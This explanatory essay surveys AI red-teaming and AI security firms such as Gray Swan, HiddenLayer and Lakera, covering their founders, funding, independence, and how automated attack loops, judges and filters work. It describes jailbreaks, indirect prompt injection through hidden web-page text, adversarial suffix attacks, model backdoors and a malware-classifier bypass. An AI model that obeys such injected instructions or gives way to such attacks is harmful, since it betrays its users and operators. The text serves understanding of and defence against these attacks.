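# AI red-teaming and AI security companies founded by adversarial machine learning researchers

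## What do AI red-teaming companies sell, and what would make them independent?

AI red-teaming companies attack AI systems with their operators' permission, to find weaknesses before hostile attackers do. Many also sell software that blocks attacks. Since 2019, researchers in adversarial machine learning, the field that studies how AI systems fail under attack, have founded several of these companies, and their customers now include developers of the most capable models. Gray Swan, whose founders come from Carnegie Mellon University, displays the logos of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on its home page. These companies give attack researchers a way to earn a living outside universities and AI laboratories. It is less clear whether they leave researchers free to attack any model and publish the results, which depends a good deal on what the companies sell and to whom.

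### The vocabulary of attack

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how people can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how to prevent it. A machine learning model learns patterns from examples instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so an attacker can search for inputs on which those patterns go wrong. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives a well-known example in which small changes to the image of a stop sign led vision software to classify it as a speed limit sign.

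Attacks on language models, the programs behind chatbots, are often written in ordinary text. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model do what its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a homework tutor that refuses to give finished answers might give them if a pupil asks it to play a teacher reading the marking key aloud. In a prompt injection, the model follows instructions placed in material it reads, such as a web page or an email, against the wishes of its user or operator. An assistant comparing hotels might recommend the worst one because that hotel's page contains an instruction to praise it, written in white letters on a white background. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. Usage varies; Vassilev and colleagues call the hotel case "indirect prompt injection" and also use "prompt injection" for some attacks that the user types.

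Red teaming means attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses before others do. For example, a bank might invite outsiders to try to get its chatbot to promise an interest-free loan. The term comes from security, where a red team is a group authorized to imitate an adversary. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) uses it more loosely, for tests that outsiders run on released models, possibly without the developer's agreement. This looser usage obscures the fact that whoever gives permission for a test can also withdraw it.

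A guardrail is a separate filter that checks a model's inputs or outputs and blocks any that break a policy. At the same bank, it might be a program that stops any reply containing another customer's account number.

### What the firms sell

Testing before release is the product closest to academic attack research. The customer supplies a model or an application, and the firm attacks it and reports the attacks that worked. People do some of this work, and software does much of the rest. *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab* (Link, 2026), the company's announcement of a $40 million funding round, describes Shade, an AI agent that attacks a customer's system before deployment and during routine software checks. Testing can also continue after release, since business applications change all the time. ASAPP, which supplies AI to businesses, continuously screens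 its own systems for more than 50 types of vulnerability with tools from a firm named Promptfoo, according to Help Net Security's *ASAPP expands adversarial testing for enterprise AI systems*.

Some AI security companies sell guardrails, which are filters that run in production. Gray Swan sells one called Cygnal, and Lakera, a firm with research centres in Zurich and San Francisco, sells Lakera Guard alongside a testing product, Lakera Red. With Cygnal, the customer sets a policy and the filter blocks inputs and outputs that break it. Speed matters because the filter sits between the user and every reply. ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle* reports that Lakera detects more than 98% of attacks, with a delay under 50 milliseconds and a false alarm rate below 0.5%. The article does not name the attacks behind these figures, so the 98% is of little use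 to a buyer.

Each of the two products helps improve the other. Gray Swan runs Arena, a public competition that pays cash prizes to people who break AI models, and Link reports that the company trains both Shade and Cygnal on the more than one million attack records from Arena. An attack therefore remains useful to the company after the test that found it, and it is probably more valuable while competitors don't know about it.

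Scanning model files for tampering is a different service. Many users get a model as a file, often downloaded free from a public site. The file can carry ordinary malicious code, or it can contain a backdoor, a hidden change that makes the model misbehave when a particular signal appears, such as a small white square in a picture. In *Scan and validate every AI model*, HiddenLayer offers to inspect a model's layers, numerical contents and lineage for signs of either. Dang, a vice-president at the company, says its scanner checks open models for malware, software vulnerabilities and backdoors before they enter a catalogue that Microsoft curates for its cloud customers. McRee, who teaches for the security training body SANS, recommends scanning a model before loading it, after training it and again before deploying it, since somebody may alter the file in storage. These scans don't measure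 resistance to jailbreaks, because a model that nobody has tampered with can still give way to the first jailbreak a user tries.

### Who buys

Frontier laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable AI models, want their own models attacked. They can retrain a model when an attack works, and they can report results in its system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards at release. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the laboratories' industry body, says they hope to get confirmation of safety claims, independence of method, and extra expertise from outside assessors.

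Unlike an AI laboratory, a bank or retailer has usually not built the model behind its chatbot and cannot retrain it. It can put a filter around the model, limit the databases and tools the model can reach, and test the whole system before customers use it. It also has narrower concerns, such as the chatbot offering an interest-free loan, than a laboratory that has to consider every way millions of people might use the model.

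Gray Swan serves both kinds of customer, more than 20 in all by Link's count, and claims a mention in 11 recent system cards. It also uses its work for the laboratories to attract other customers. The headline of the funding announcement is that every major frontier laboratory trusts the company, and one of its investors remarks there that corporate security teams now apply the same bar to their own AI systems. If a laboratory dropped the firm, Gray Swan would lose that reference as well as the fees. Business customers also need a frank account of how easily a laboratory's model breaks, and they may be asking a firm that has the same laboratory as a client.

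### Three places for an attack researcher to work

Before these firms existed, people who wanted to attack AI models for a living could work at a university or a frontier laboratory. Now they can also start or join a company. The three options differ in pay, computing power, access to models and freedom to publish.

Pay differs in form as well as amount between AI laboratories, testing firms and universities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI developers, notes that many experts in the field hold equity in frontier AI companies. A researcher at a laboratory can therefore own part of the company whose systems they attack. A founder owns shares in the testing firm, which pay off if the firm grows or is bought. A professor's salary depends on neither event, though a professor has to find research money elsewhere.

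The major laboratories have far more computing power than outside testers. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes an experiment on gpt-oss, a set of OpenAI models that anyone can download. Staff trained the models towards harmful abilities to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do with them. OpenAI asked outsiders to review the method and results instead of repeating the work because, it said, few organisations outside the major laboratories have the infrastructure to do so. OpenAI is judging its own rivals and critics here, but the claim is plausible for experiments that involve large-scale training. It applies much less to jailbreaks, where the attacker mostly needs to send text to a model and read the replies.

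University researchers' greatest disadvantage is access. Longpre and colleagues found in March 2024 that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited independent research into most sensitive model flaws, and that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning or appeal. Serious attack research also needs things that an ordinary account rarely provides: the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word, the version of the model before safety training, and a copy that does not change during the experiment. In *Early access for safety testing*, OpenAI invites safety researchers to apply for access to models before release, but it must approve each applicant. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that knowing people at OpenAI helped.

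A laboratory's own red team can work on its models long before anyone outside sees them. An outside company can get some of this access by contract. OpenAI says outside assessors have received early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards, and in some cases the reasoning a model writes out before it answers.

University researchers are generally the most free to publish and laboratory employees the least, with testing companies somewhere in between. A university researcher needs no employer's approval to publish an embarrassing result, although fear of losing an account or being sued has made some cautious about what they study and release. A laboratory employee works for the company that the result would embarrass. Testing companies do publish, sometimes jointly with governments and laboratories. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*,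 for example, reports on a paper that this US government centre wrote with Gray Swan, the UK AI Security Institute and several frontier laboratories, using data from a public attack competition. Testing companies are less free to publish their work for private customers, who have usually bought the findings along with the attack.

### Five tests of independence

Independent attack capacity means the people, tools and access that let someone other than a model's developer choose to attack the model and publish the result. Every party in this market likes to use the word "independent", so it helps to break it into questions whose answers an outsider could check.

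- Who chooses the target? The tester should be able to pick the model, and the kind of failure to look for, without asking its developer.
- Who grants access? The developer should not be able to end the work by closing an account or letting a contract lapse.
- Who pays? No developer under attack should supply so much of the tester's income that the tester could not afford to lose it.
- Who decides on publication? An unwelcome result should be able to appear without the developer's approval, if necessary after a delay for repairs.
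- Does the capacity survive a change of owner? After a sale, the people and tools should still be available for use against any model, the new owner's included.

Commercial red teaming tends to fail in its choice of targets, because customers such as banks understandably pay only for tests that address their own concerns. Gray Swan promises in *The Red Team Your AI Hasn't Faced Yet* to fit every engagement to the customer's own model, policies and concerns. Public reward schemes also steer attackers. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which invites outsiders to report flaws, accepts prompt injections that hijack its agents only if the attack works at least half the time. An injection that works one time in five would not qualify, but it would still be a serious problem for an agent that reads thousands of emails.

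Only the developer can grant access to an unreleased model. For released models, Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers promise not to sue or suspend people who do research in good faith. They also suggested that developers could let universities or nonprofits decide who qualifies, so that developers would no longer choose their own critics.

Other industries have the most experience with financial tests of independence. Brundage and colleagues report that in those industries a client typically counts as a threat to an auditor's independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of the firm's annual fees. They doubt that this threshold would work for AI, because there are so few frontier developers that a specialist firm could hardly stay below it. Payment should also never depend on the result, and OpenAI says that its payments to assessors never do. Brundage and colleagues consider this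 rule necessary but insufficient, since a tester may still suspect that the next contract depends on favorable findings. They are writing about auditors, who vouch for a company to the public. A firm that privately looks for bugs needs less independence from its client, but once the client cites the firm in a system card, the public relies on the firm in much the same way.

OpenAI reviews and approves what its outside assessors publish, checking for confidentiality and factual accuracy. It names several reports that were published after such a review, including one on GPT-5 by the security firm Irregular. These reports show that testers can get approval, but readers can't tell from them whether testers chose not to submit other findings. Testing companies can also have their own reason to keep findings private. Gray Swan advertises that it tests customers against mostly unpublished attacks,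 and once an attack appears in a paper, the company can no longer sell it as a secret.

The ownership test now applies to real acquisitions. OpenAI (2026) announced in March that it would buy Promptfoo, whose testing tools OpenAI says are trusted by more than a quarter of Fortune 500 companies, and promised to keep building the open-source version. Anyone can still use that code to test OpenAI's models, but the people who know best how to improve it would be working for one of the developers it tests. Lakera's buyer, Check Point, is an established security vendor, so the doubt there is whether it will want to pay for research that doesn't help it sell products.

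A firm can pass some of these tests and fail others, even in the same week. Imagine that two professors founded a company called Halyard. A frontier laboratory pays it 40% of its income to attack unreleased models, and thirty banks pay the rest for a filter. The laboratory sets the scope, opens the accounts and approves any paper, so this contract fails on target, access, pay and publication. It is also Halyard's only work that can catch a flaw before a model is released. On Fridays the staff attack released models from every developer through ordinary paid accounts, and they publish the results each quarter without asking anyone's permission. This work passes on target and publication, but it passes on access only until a developer enforces its terms of service. It fails on pay because the laboratory could respond to bad results by ending its contract. If a security vendor bought Halyard,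 the filter would continue because it has paying customers, but the quarterly study, which brings in no money, would last only as long as the new management wanted it. If the professors had kept their university posts and released their attack tools under an open licence, they could restart the study with fewer people and a smaller budget.

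## Who founded these companies, and how many came from attack research?

Of the six companies in the table below, three grew out of university research into how models fail, and only Gray Swan's founders were already known for attacking language models. They had published attacks on AI models before they sold protection against them, and they kept their university posts. They therefore fit the common description of these firms as the work of adversarial machine learning researchers, but several of their competitors fit it poorly. HiddenLayer's founders came from an antivirus company whose product other people had broken, and one of Irregular's founders used to run wildfire detection projects at Google.

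### Robust Intelligence and the trouble with predictions

Yaron Singer came to the subject through a start-up that kept producing wrong answers. Warner tells the story in *A Robust Safeguard for Generative AI*, a profile written for Sequoia. The account is friendly, since Sequoia was the investment firm that first backed Singer. As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Singer designed algorithms and wanted to try them on real data. "As an academic, nobody would talk to me, and I needed data," he recalls. So he started BIDWAVE, a company that calculated how much to pay people for posting advertisements on social media.

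Singer traced the wrong answers to the point where one program passes its results to another. In his example of a route planner, a machine learning model predicts how long each stretch of road will take, and an algorithm then picks the fastest route as if those predictions were facts. If the model underestimates the delay on one bridge by ten minutes, the planner will send drivers over that bridge because of the mistake, since choosing the shortest predicted time favors roads where the model has guessed too low.

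The example involves no attacker, although someone who could influence the predictions could also choose where the drivers go. Singer's starting point was therefore broader than adversarial machine learning. He wanted to know what happens when people rely on a model that is wrong, whether or not someone caused the error on purpose.

Singer went on to teach at Harvard, where Kojin Oshiba, an undergraduate, got special permission to join his graduate seminar. They began writing papers together. After receiving tenure early, Singer wanted to see his research used, and he asked Oshiba to start a company with him. Oshiba agreed before asking what the company would do. Singer later gave up his professorship.

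Customers were harder to convince. Late in 2019 Singer ran a pilot for JP Morgan Chase that exposed weaknesses in the bank's predictive models, but an engineer there concluded that the bank didn't need such a product. Bill Coughran, a Sequoia partner and former vice-president of engineering at Google, became the first investor and introduced Singer to a more receptive manager at the bank. In February 2020 that manager promised a budget within six months, and the pandemic began a month later.

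Robust Intelligence made its first sale in September 2020, to the travel company Expedia. The product, which the company called an AI firewall, was still a mock-up drawn in a design program. Expedia's vice-president of data science was at least as interested in quality assurance as in security. Many of his researchers had doctorates but lacked coding experience, and he hoped the software would find faults in their models. Three months before delivery, seven of Robust Intelligence's twelve employees left, discouraged that a year and a half of work had produced one customer. The remaining five delivered on time, and JP Morgan Chase, Deloitte, Intuit and the US government later became customers.

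Calcalist's *Cisco to acquire Yaron Singer’s Robust Intelligence to enhance AI security* gives 2021 as the company's founding year, which can't be right if Expedia bought its product in 2020. The better date is 2019, given the pitches late that year. Calcalist also reports that the company raised $44 million in total, some of it from Cisco, which bought the company in 2024.

The company nearly lost its market in January 2023. A consulting firm was about to sign a contract worth at least a million dollars when the firm's chief executive returned from the World Economic Forum, where everyone had been talking about language models. He doubted that a product built for predictive models was still relevant. Other customers also paused their spending. Oshiba and two engineers set out to build a filter for language models in six weeks, and within six months the entire company was working on guardrails.

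This was probably the right business decision, and Singer had expected such a shift since graduate school. But it also shows how quickly customers can redirect a research company. Banks and travel sites still used predictive models, and a tenured professor could have kept studying how those models fail, but Singer's company could not afford to because nobody was paying for that work any more.

### Gray Swan and the Carnegie Mellon group

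For Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, by contrast, language models made their existing research suddenly valuable. By Link's account, they had spent more than a decade studying how AI systems fail under attack. In July 2023 they and two colleagues published *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Its first author, Zou, was their doctoral student. The team found that adding certain strings of characters to a forbidden request got openly downloadable models to comply, and the same strings also worked on ChatGPT, Claude and Bard.

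The developers of those chatbots became Gray Swan's customers. *Vojska od 15.000 hakera ovog AI startupa testira Claude, GPT-5 i Gemini*, in Forbes BiH, the magazine's Bosnian edition, dates the company's founding to 2023 and credits the founders' record as hackers for its early foothold at the laboratories. Besides the three laboratories on Gray Swan's home page, the article lists Meta, xAI and ByteDance as clients.

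Gray Swan launched publicly in July 2024 with a testing tool called Shade and a language model called Cygnet, which the team had trained to resist attack. The company described its leadership as two Carnegie Mellon faculty members and two founders of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit (Gray Swan, 2024). Later lists of the company's founders are shorter.

One is Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center. In *California's Controversial AI Bill*, Friedman called him a co-founder of Gray Swan and pointed out that the Center's lobbying arm had co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on AI safety. The bill proposed auditing requirements, so Hendrycks might have profited through Gray Swan from a law that his own organisation promoted. Eight days later, Gray Swan (2024) called him an adviser. The company said that it took no position on the bill and would never become a compliance auditor. It also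 announced that Hendrycks would give up his entire financial stake, to avoid even the appearance of a conflict, and stay on as an unpaid adviser. "Adviser" probably understates his early role, since he had held a stake until then and the company discussed him in a statement about its "founding team".

The other is Andy Zou, the student who led the 2023 paper. AI Frontiers' *Andy Zou*, the biography accompanying his April 2025 article, calls him a co-founder and the chief technology officer of Gray Swan. Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security*, the company's current account of its leadership, lists only Fredrikson and Kolter as co-founders, and Link's funding announcement of May 2026 names the same two. A leadership page is weak evidence about who started a company because it shows who runs it now, whereas Zou could have corrected an error in his own biography. Most likely, he co-founded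 the company, was its chief technology officer in 2025, and is no longer part of its publicly listed leadership.

Both professors kept their posts at Carnegie Mellon. Fredrikson is an associate professor there, according to Welcome to the Jungle's *Gray Swan AI*, a company profile on a jobs site. He was still running Gray Swan in October 2026, when Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reported on $300,000 in new prize money for people who jailbreak AI models. Kolter heads the university's machine learning department, sits on OpenAI's board and is a chief expert at the engineering company Bosch. He describes himself as Gray Swan's chief technical adviser, while the company calls him its chief scientist. Younger researchers also combine posts. Robey's home page lists a postdoctoral position at Carnegie Mellon, advised by Kolter, an affiliation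 with Gray Swan, and work on jailbreaking robots.

Gray Swan's $40 million round in May 2026 valued the company at $200 million, according to Forbes BiH. The venture capital firms Wing and Madrona led the round. Link also lists the trading firm Hudson River Trading and the investment arms of Samsung and Snowflake among the investors. Snowflake, a data company, has built Gray Swan's filter into its own AI products. No frontier laboratory is on Link's list, though the laboratories can still influence Gray Swan as customers.

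### Haize Labs and the road not taken to Stanford

Leonard Tang belongs to the same research community as Zou but is at a slightly earlier stage of his career. He studied mathematics and computer science at Harvard and did research on adversarial robustness, the ability of a model to withstand hostile inputs. *PixMix*, a 2022 paper he wrote with Zou, Hendrycks and three others, describes a method that blends training pictures with complex patterns such as fractals so that vision models cope better with unusual or hostile images. Within about two years, some of the six were involved in two competing companies.

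Stanford admitted Tang to its doctoral programme in computer science, but he started a company instead. According to AI Engineer's *Leonard Tang*, a conference biography, he founded Haize Labs in 2023 with Richard Liu and Steve Li. A press report collected on Simplify's jobs page, *Haize Labs*, puts the start in 2024, based on a later announcement by Tang. The founders may have begun in 2023 and gone full-time in 2024.

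Investors didn't seem to mind the missing doctorate. According to reports collected by Simplify, Haize Labs raised about $1 million from individual investors, then $12.5 million at a $100 million valuation in a round led by the venture firm General Catalyst. By one count, the company was about seven months old when it reached that valuation. Its clients soon included Anthropic and OpenAI. *Beacon buys New York’s Haize Labs to boost AI reliability* (Nichols, 2026) also lists Air Canada, Deloitte and the games company Epic Games. Beacon bought Haize Labs in September 2026.

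Tang's choice is more relevant to the career question than Kolter's, because Tang gave up the training that normally leads to a secure academic job, while Kolter kept his when he started a company. If many students with Tang's interests did the same, universities would have fewer people to do the attack research that companies now build on.

### HiddenLayer and the attack on Cylance

HiddenLayer traces its origin to "a real-world adversarial artificial intelligence attack in 2019". At the time, its three founders, Christopher Sestito, Tanner Burns and James Ballard, worked at Cylance, which sold antivirus software based on machine learning. Sestito led threat research there. HiddenLayer says attackers studied Cylance's model until they could produce files that would evade detection and "infect every Cylance customer".

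The attackers were security researchers who published what they had done. Dark Reading's *Startup Aims to Secure AI, Machine Learning Development* (2022) identifies them as staff of Skylight Cyber. They appended text strings copied from the video game Rocket League to malicious programs. The programs were as dangerous as before, but the model now classified most of them as harmless.

BlackBerry (2019), which owned Cylance by then, explained why this worked. The product measured properties of each file, called features, and a model calculated a score from them. The researchers had found a type of feature that they could add to any file to pull its score towards "safe". To fix this, BlackBerry added checks for tampered features, adjusted the model to detect when a few features had too much influence on the score, and removed the features that were easiest to fake.

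Skylight and BlackBerry gave different accounts of how serious the flaw was. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* quotes Skylight's researchers as saying they got all of the ten most common malicious programs of May 2019 past the model, and close to 90% of a larger sample of 384. Dark Reading gives 84%. BlackBerry replied that the bypass was not universal, since it defeated one component of a product that also monitored a computer's memory and controlled which scripts could run. Both claims can be true, because Skylight measured how many files the model misjudged and BlackBerry was describing the whole product. BlackBerry mentioned no infected customers. Spring, who wrote the notice on the flaw for CERT, a US centre that catalogues software vulnerabilities, says Cylance patched it on 21 July, three days after Skylight published.

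HiddenLayer's version is therefore exaggerated, though there is no reason to doubt that the episode shaped the founders. Sestito says they led the relief effort and realised that any organisation using machine learning in its products would face the same problem. They launched HiddenLayer on 19 July 2022, three years and a day after Skylight's publication. Unlike Fredrikson and Kolter, they learned about adversarial machine learning by dealing with its consequences, which may have prepared them better for selling to corporate security departments.

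Of the people in this story, the two Skylight researchers, Ashkenazy and Zini, best fit the definition of independent attack capacity. They picked their own target and worked without a university post or a contract with the company they attacked. They decided not to contact BlackBerry before publishing because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week.

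HiddenLayer has raised far more money than the firms with academic founders. Ten Eleven Ventures led its $6 million seed round, according to the company's launch announcement, *Startup emerges from stealth mode after raising $6 million in seed funding*. A $50 million round followed, and HiddenLayer (2026) announced a further $100 million in September, bringing the total for the three rounds to $156 million. Arghire (2026) reports in *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security* that the new money will go into protecting AI coding agents while they run. Earlier investors include the venture funds of Microsoft, IBM and the bank Capital One, so Microsoft owns part of the company that scans models for Microsoft's catalogue. According to AI Engineer, all three founders are still at HiddenLayer, with Sestito as chief executive, Burns as chief scientist and Ballard as chief information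 officer.

### Irregular, Lakera and the product builders

Gray Swan mostly tests whether an attacker can make a model misbehave. Irregular also tests what harm a model could do if someone used it as a weapon, such as whether it can get past antivirus software or carry out a hacking operation by itself. A founder doing this work needs to understand computer intrusion at least as well as the weaknesses of neural networks.

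Dan Lahav and Omer Nevo founded Irregular in 2023 under the name Pattern Labs. Calcalist's *Secret AI startup Irregular surfaces with $80M to test artificial intelligence limits* describes Lahav as a former AI researcher at IBM whose work made the cover of *Nature*, and Nevo as a serial entrepreneur and former development manager at Google Research. They met through competitive debating, in which Nevo has been world champion. Calcalist describes neither man as a specialist in attacking models.

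Irregular raised its $80 million in two rounds a few weeks apart. Sequoia put $30 million into the first and joined Redpoint and others in the second, of about $50 million. Irregular then had 25 employees and already earned millions of dollars from customers including OpenAI and Anthropic. It also worked for the UK government. Three years before Irregular was founded, Robust Intelligence had needed a cold message on LinkedIn to win its first customer, but by 2023 the laboratories were looking for testers.

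Ynetnews' *Check Point acquires Lakera for $300 million to bolster AI security features* describes Lakera's founders as former Google and Meta AI experts and gives 2021 as the company's founding year. "Expert" could mean a researcher or an engineer, and neither job necessarily involves attacking models. Lakera later gained extensive experience of attacks through Gandalf, a public testing platform that has collected more than 80 million attack records.

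Protect AI, which secures machine learning systems, was also founded by people who build AI products. Ian Swanson was its co-founder and chief executive when Palo Alto Networks agreed to buy it in April 2025 (Palo Alto Networks, 2025).

### The firms compared

| Firm | Founded | Founders' background | Money raised before any sale | Early or prominent customers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | 2019 | Harvard professor and his former student | $44 million | Expedia, JP Morgan Chase |
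| Lakera | 2021 | AI specialists from Google and Meta | – | Fortune 500 companies |
| HiddenLayer | 2022 | Security and machine learning staff of Cylance | $156 million | Microsoft |
| Gray Swan | 2023 | Carnegie Mellon professors and their doctoral student | $40 million (May 2026 round) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta |
| Haize Labs | 2023 | Harvard graduates, one with research on adversarial robustness | About $13.5 million | Anthropic, OpenAI |
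| Irregular | 2023 | Former IBM researcher and former Google Research manager | $80 million | OpenAI, Anthropic, UK government |

Six firms are a small sample, and a wider one would change the proportions. Academics also founded Mindgard, Invariant Labs and Virtue AI, while software engineers and security practitioners founded Promptfoo and Dreadnode. Broadly, attack researchers founded a good part of the industry, and people from security and engineering founded the rest. Founders' backgrounds also seem to be a poor predictor of fundraising, since the two best-funded firms in the table have no academic founders.

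### Who left the university?

Singer is the only professor in the table who gave up his post. Fredrikson and Kolter kept theirs. Tang decided against an academic career before properly starting one. The founders of HiddenLayer had no academic posts to leave, so their company is little evidence of whether attack researchers are moving out of universities. It does show that attack researchers now compete with security professionals for the same customers.

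Holding a university post as well as a company one helps researchers stay independent. If Gray Swan closed, its two professors would still have jobs and students, and they could still publish attacks on any model they could reach. Singer had no such protection when his customers stopped paying in 2023.

The arrangement also gave Fredrikson and Kolter considerable power over Zou, who in 2025 was both their doctoral student and chief technology officer of the company the three had founded. They had a financial interest in whether a new attack became a chapter of his thesis or joined the unpublished attacks that Gray Swan advertises to its customers. There is no sign that they held back a paper for this reason, and the group has continued to publish. But a university normally expects an adviser to have no stake in whether a student's work is published, and Hendrycks gave up his stake when he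 faced a conflict of interest over the California bill.

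## How do the products attack and protect AI systems, and how is success measured?

These companies build their products from similar parts. A testing product needs a part that writes attacks and one that decides whether they worked, while a filter needs one that tells attacks from ordinary messages. These parts are often machine learning models that make mistakes, so the percentages vendors advertise depend on those mistakes as well as on the system under test.

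### The testing loop

Automated red teaming usually runs in a loop. An attacking model writes a message meant to achieve a goal, and the system being tested (the target) replies. A judge, which may be another model or a simple program, scores how close the reply came to the goal. The attacking model uses the score to write its next attempt, and the loop continues until an attempt succeeds or the budget runs out.

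Suppose the goal is to get a bank's chatbot to promise an interest-free loan. The chatbot refuses the first message outright, which scores 0 out of 10. Its reply to the fourth message mentions special terms for some customers, which scores 4. The attacking model then drops its first approach and writes variations on the fourth message, and by the thirtieth attempt the chatbot may have promised the loan. Nobody has to know in advance which approach will work, and the loop can run overnight for every goal on the bank's list.

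According to The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies*, Promptfoo's product tests a customer's application through its chat window or programming interface, using models that imitate users and attackers. When an attack succeeds, the product records it, analyses why it worked and refines the test to look for deeper faults. Some of these faults involve no attacker, such as a homework tutor that offers political opinions.

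Simpler scanners don't use the model's replies to adjust later prompts. Garak, a widely used free tool, sends prepared prompts to a model, and a judge marks each reply as a success or failure for the attacker. The attack success rate is the share of attempts marked as successes. A fixed list of prompts takes few resources to run and is easy to repeat after a repair, but the scanner can't refine a prompt that almost worked.

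### When the judge is wrong

Many judges are crude. A program that looks for common refusal phrases will count an attack as successful if the chatbot refuses in words that aren't on its list. In *When Scanners Lie* (2026), Erez, Hofman and colleagues at Fujitsu's research arm measured how much the choice of judge matters. They ran Garak, whose own judges mostly follow fixed rules, against three models, then had a language model judge the same roughly 23,000 pairs of prompts and replies.

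The two sets of judges disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of 25 attack categories. In six categories they disagreed on more than half, and in one on 97%. The team found that reported success rates could vary by up to 33% in either direction depending on the judge. They used another language model as a referee and checked it against human labels. Measured against this referee, better judging raised accuracy from 72% to 89%, which still leaves about one reply in nine misjudged.

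A lenient judge is a bigger problem in a loop, because each attempt is another chance for a false success. If the judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts and its errors are independent, the chance that it passes at least one of 50 failed attempts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. A loop that stops at the first pass would then report a success that never happened. The chance could be even higher, because the attacking model learns to produce whatever the judge rewards. A judge that is too strict scores real successes as failures, so the loop abandons approaches that worked.

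A person can catch false successes by reading the transcripts of reported successes, because there are usually few of them. Hardly anyone will read thousands of reported failures, so a strict judge's mistakes are more likely to remain in the final report.

The judge can also make two equally weak models look different. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give an example in which attacks on models A and B really succeed half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the replies from each. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for A and 60% for B. This happens if the judge recognises 76% of real successes against A and wrongly passes 16% of failures, while the figures for B are 90% and 30%:

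- Model A: 0.5 × 76% + 0.5 × 16% = 46%
- Model B: 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 30% = 60%

The example is invented, but the problem has occurred in practice. Chouldechova and her colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, cite an earlier study in which judges often mistook a safe kind of reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this error with other models. A vendor that reports only an overall accuracy figure for its judge therefore hasn't shown that the judge can rank models.

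### Attacks from the public

The companies also collect attacks from people, who often find ones that the software misses. On a subset of the tests in *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), an automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Human contestants, as a group, succeeded every time, though the contest had more than 500 participants.

Gray Swan's Arena attracts such people with prize money, and Link counts more than 15,000 of them. Lakera's Gandalf offers no prize money but has attracted more than a million players. They had submitted over 40 million prompts and password guesses by the time Lakera's own staff published *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025).

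In Gandalf, a chatbot knows a password and the player tries to extract it. Each level uses different defences. Players type their guess into a separate box and move to the next level if it is right. This is a better test of success than any language model's judgment, because a password is either right or wrong. The game also records how people change their approach after a refusal, which a fixed list of attacks can't capture.

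Every Gandalf player is trying to get a password, and Pfister and colleagues acknowledge that this limits what the data can show about other applications. Someone who is very good at Gandalf may not know how to make an AI agent transfer money, and a filter trained on players' attempts may not recognise that kind of attack.

Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, can learn from the Arena records which approaches to try on the next target, and the company's filter, Cygnal, can learn from them to recognise similar messages. Cygnal also needs many harmless examples, or it might learn to block every message that mentions a password.

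Training both products on the same records is efficient, but it may give them the same blind spots. If no Arena contestant ever tried a kind of attack, Shade is less likely to attempt it and Cygnal is less likely to catch it. A customer who tests Cygnal with Shade could then get an excellent result because Shade didn't try the attacks that Cygnal would miss. A tester from another company would be a better check, although its data may have similar gaps.

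### Who owns the attempts?

Under Gray Swan's general *Terms of Service* (2024), users keep their rights in their inputs, so contestants don't necessarily give up ownership of the attacks they write. Unless the parties agree otherwise, however, the company may use inputs and outputs to develop and improve its services. In practice this gives Gray Swan most of the benefits of ownership, since it has a million records from all contestants, including the models' replies, while each contestant has only the few hundred messages they wrote.

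Lakera's terms for the game were similar in effect. Lakera's *Privacy Policy* (2024), which covered Gandalf, said the company logged any input and could use it to improve its services, build new ones and do research. The company could also share personal data with a company that acquired it. Nine months later, Check Point (2025) announced its purchase of Lakera and listed Gandalf's collection of attacks among the platform's strengths.

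Businesses that pay for Lakera Guard have more control over their prompts. According to Check Point's privacy data sheet, they can delete prompts and disable or restrict the storage of pseudonymized ones.

Lakera has published part of the collection. Pfister and colleagues released about 279,000 attack prompts from an experiment in autumn 2024, in which the game randomly assigned players to different models and defences. Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, lists 11 Lakera datasets with a total of about 1.2 million rows. Many of these rows are the same attacks processed in different ways. Even counting duplicates, the total is about 1.5% of the 80 million attack records that Check Point advertises.

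The released data is enough for a university group to study how people attack a chatbot, and most companies release much less. It probably isn't enough to build an equally good commercial filter. The capacity to attack models independently depends more on the contestants' skills than on this data. If Arena closed, the people who did well there could still attack models elsewhere, but they would have to start a new collection of attacks.

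### How a filter decides

A filter can check the user's message before the model receives it, the web pages and emails the model reads, or the reply before it goes out. Checking only the user's messages would miss most prompt injections. Checking replies can catch a leak however the attacker caused it, as long as the filter recognises the leak. A filter that searches for an exact password, for example, will miss it if the chatbot writes it in another form.

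Most products combine several methods. Fixed rules are good at finding text with a regular format, such as card numbers. Small trained models, called classifiers, are better at recognising attacks in ordinary language and are fast enough to check every message. A large language model can apply a policy written in plain English, but it is slower and costs more. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a paper on controlling AI agents, describes Lakera Guard as a mixture of trained detectors and rules, and LLM Guard, from Protect AI, as a toolkit that also removes personal data and secrets from messages.

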